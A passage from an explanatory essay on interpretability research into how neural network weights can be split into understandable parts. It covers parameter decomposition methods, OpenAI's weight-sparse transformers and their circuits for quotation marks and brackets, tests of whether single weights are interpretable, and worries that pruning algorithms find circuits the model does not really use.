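1. For each input, a small trained network gives every piece an importance between 0 and 1, based on how strongly the input matches the pattern the piece looks for.
2. The method multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays whole, and one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount.
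3. Training adjusts the pieces and the importances so that the output stays close to the original network's, while a penalty keeps the importances low.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the stochastic method on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered the mechanisms in all of them, including two that had been very hard for the older method. This is a better check than most methods for studying networks receive, although real networks may not be built like the artificial ones.

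Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, decomposed a two-layer transformer trained to continue a repeated sequence and recovered the two steps expected of an induction head. They also applied the method to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, which said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf, and found 96 active pieces. Suppressing the pieces specific to one athlete made GPT-2 much less likely to name his sport and had little effect on the other sentence. With the golf pieces suppressed, the model could still name Tiger Woods as golf's most famous athlete, so the edit affected only the step from athlete to sport.

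In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed an entire small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights. They also made the test stricter. A decomposition should give the right output whichever unimportant pieces are removed, but even 100 such pieces can be removed in about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to test. The new method therefore searches for the partial removals that damage the output most.

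In an invented example, 50 supposedly unimportant pieces each raise the score of an answer by 0.1, and another 50 each lower it by 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the score unchanged. If each piece has a 50% chance of removal, the score typically moves by about 0.5. But removing only the 50 that raise the score lowers it by 5, which shows that the pieces do affect it.

The resulting pieces in attention layers usually spanned several heads. One pair of pieces detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". This suggests that a head, like a unit, is often the wrong part to study. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand to change how it predicts emotions. They report that their pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features of transcoders, which WeightLens uses as substitutes for feed-forward layers. They also report a better balance between accuracy and the number of active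 pieces than transcoders gave.

### Tying the pieces to activations

Larger models were harder to split into parts. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that checking only the model's final output gives too little guidance about how to split a matrix many layers earlier. Their method compares the output of the pieces with the output of the matrix they came from. It also pairs each piece with a feature of the model's activations, so that the piece is active only when the feature is.

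They tested one matrix in each of three models. For each matrix, they trained every method on 2 billion tokens, with an average of 32 pieces active at a time. A language model then saw four examples that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out, which guessing would do 20% of the time. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, the language model was right 62% of the time for the new method's pieces and 20% of the time for those of the 2026 method with deliberate damage. The tokens that activated the new pieces also overlapped much less, with an average score of 0.03 compared with 0.44, where 1 would mean complete overlap.

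The comparison is weaker evidence against the older method than it appears, because Bushnaq and colleagues had developed that method on a much smaller model and decomposed every layer together. Adding a check on the matrix's own output improved the older method's results, which supports the argument about guidance.

Cao and colleagues also recovered pieces that match a known circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, including some that detect a repeated name and others that copy the answer. They did not use the known circuit in training, so the match is a good independent check.

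But their method drops the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that any unimportant pieces can be removed. Tests of those requirements had given mixed or negative results. Dropping them is reasonable for explaining what a matrix does with ordinary text, but on unusual text, pieces that only reproduce the matrix's past outputs could behave quite differently from the matrix.

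### Training with almost no connections

Researchers can force a network to develop simple parts during training instead of looking for them in a finished network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

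Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average activity. These circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task.

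The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first layer, one unit is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may well serve other functions too. Only some parts of the circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data.

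A circuit for closing lists gave the best evidence that such explanations are correct. Python marks a list with square brackets, so a list inside a list must end with two closing brackets. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough.

Suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15 (these figures are invented). After 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit is right in both cases. After 40 tokens, two open brackets give an average of only 0.05, so the circuit wrongly predicts a single closing bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found that the whole model made it with long lists. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make the model close a simple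 list twice, and it did. Nobody had used these cases to find the circuit, and someone who thought the model counted brackets properly would not have expected either mistake.

However, the researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined closely, and chose those three because they looked simple. The circuit that tracks whether a variable is text or a set was only partly interpretable.

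For a given model size, training with fewer nonzero weights also makes a model worse at predicting code. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits, but requires more computing. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same capability, both for training and for use. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones. A post by one of the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, explains that the team accepts this "terrible cost" because sparse weights guarantee that a circuit has no accidental links.

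### Whether a single weight has a meaning

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether the weights that remain after sparse training can be understood individually. They set one weight to zero and found the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote up to 100 short rules, each as a small program, to describe what those places had in common.

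A rule passed if it met three conditions:

- Restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage.
- Restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%.
- The rule applied to at most half of the text.

The rule for one weight in OpenAI's model was that the current word is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight only at those words undid all of the damage, while restoring it everywhere else undid none.

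The researchers also tested Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. They tested two more models, one sparse and one ordinary, which Drori (2026) trained on simple stories in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights with a rule that passed. In the last column, a rule counted only if its average score over ten new samples passed reliably.

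| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, ordinary | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most useful, because a rule can pass on one sample by luck. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these figures. Drori's pair is the fairest comparison, because the two models have the same design and training text. The sparse model's surviving weights were about six times as likely to pass as the other model's.

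Most of the surviving weights failed, even in the sparse models. Some may have a role that the rules couldn't express, since nearly all the rules concerned a word or its immediate neighbours. Among the weights that affected predictions most, about a quarter passed. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

A rule describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight does in those cases. In one unit that responds to numbers, for example, separate weights mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. One would still have to follow the unit's output to find out what the model uses it for.

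### Whether the parts are found or imposed

All these methods search very many possible divisions and report one that looks simple, so the simplicity could come from the search instead of the network. Christensen and Smith describe how this can happen when a decomposition covers only a few inputs. The pieces that the original network doesn't need for those inputs can take on new computations, which may produce a smaller circuit that the original never used. They tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time.

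Drori found the same problem in circuits from sparse models. He reproduced OpenAI's main result on two of three tasks in ordinary English, but on the third only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the non-sparse model. He also invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The pruning algorithm found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn it. For a similar task with the correct pronouns, the circuit had about 10 parts. A small, accurate circuit is therefore weaker evidence about how the model works than it seems.

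In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori gave the pruning algorithm only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right word an average probability of 81%, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. But many of the circuits gave the right word almost no probability, because the algorithm had found a rule that fitted its examples but that the model didn't use.

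Drori says his results count against the pruning algorithm, not against sparse training. That seems right, because a sparse model's few connections belong to the model, no matter who studies it. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted new mistakes by the full model, a test that these misleading circuits would probably have failed.

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition commented on Drori's post that removing many parts at once can produce almost any result, because the damage from some removals can cancel the damage from others. He recommends removing random or deliberately harmful combinations of parts, as the later decomposition methods do. An invented circuit is much less likely to pass these tests. The search for the most harmful combinations needs limits, however, because it can also break a correct circuit by exploiting random noise.

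Better tests don't remove the choice between A + B and C + D in the matrix above, because both are exact and different inputs favour different splits. The choice isn't arbitrary, since a network receives some inputs more often than others, and one can measure how many pieces each split needs for them. But a claim about a network's parts should include the inputs it applies to. Someone who decomposes a language model using Python code may find different parts from someone who uses stories, and both could be right about the text they used.

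Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that studying a sparse model's weights directly avoids the question of whether the parts are artifacts of a decomposition. But sparse training raises a different question because it changes the network.

### Whether sparse models resemble ordinary ones

A sparse model could learn a different way of doing a task because the usual way needs too many connections. The networks that add on a circle show that this is possible, since changing their attention was enough to move them from one procedure towards another. If a sparse model does learn a different way, its circuits would correctly explain how it does the task, but not how the models people use do it.

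Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that sparse and ordinary models are alike. Both have difficulty predicting much the same tokens. Ordinary models of similar ability also closed long nested lists wrongly, as the researchers had predicted from the sparse circuit. This shared error is more specific evidence than similar overall performance, but ordinary models might make it for a different reason.

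They also built a more direct link between sparse and ordinary models, which they call a bridge. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained ordinary one, translating between the two models' activations before each attention and feed-forward layer. The training objective favored matching the ordinary model's outputs even when part of the computation ran in one model and part in the other.

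The researchers then gave both models text that began with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they worked out how to change the signal for the type of mark so that it indicated a single quotation mark. They translated this change and applied it to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. In a second task, the model had to end a line with a colon or start a new line. A translated change made the colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first task.

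These experiments show that a signal identified in a sparse model can help control an ordinary one. They don't show that the two models compute the signal in the same way, because training pushed the models to have activations that translate well. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they changed only one hand-picked signal in each task. A stronger test would translate every step of a circuit from the sparse model and check whether disabling each step in the ordinary model causes the mistakes the circuit predicts.
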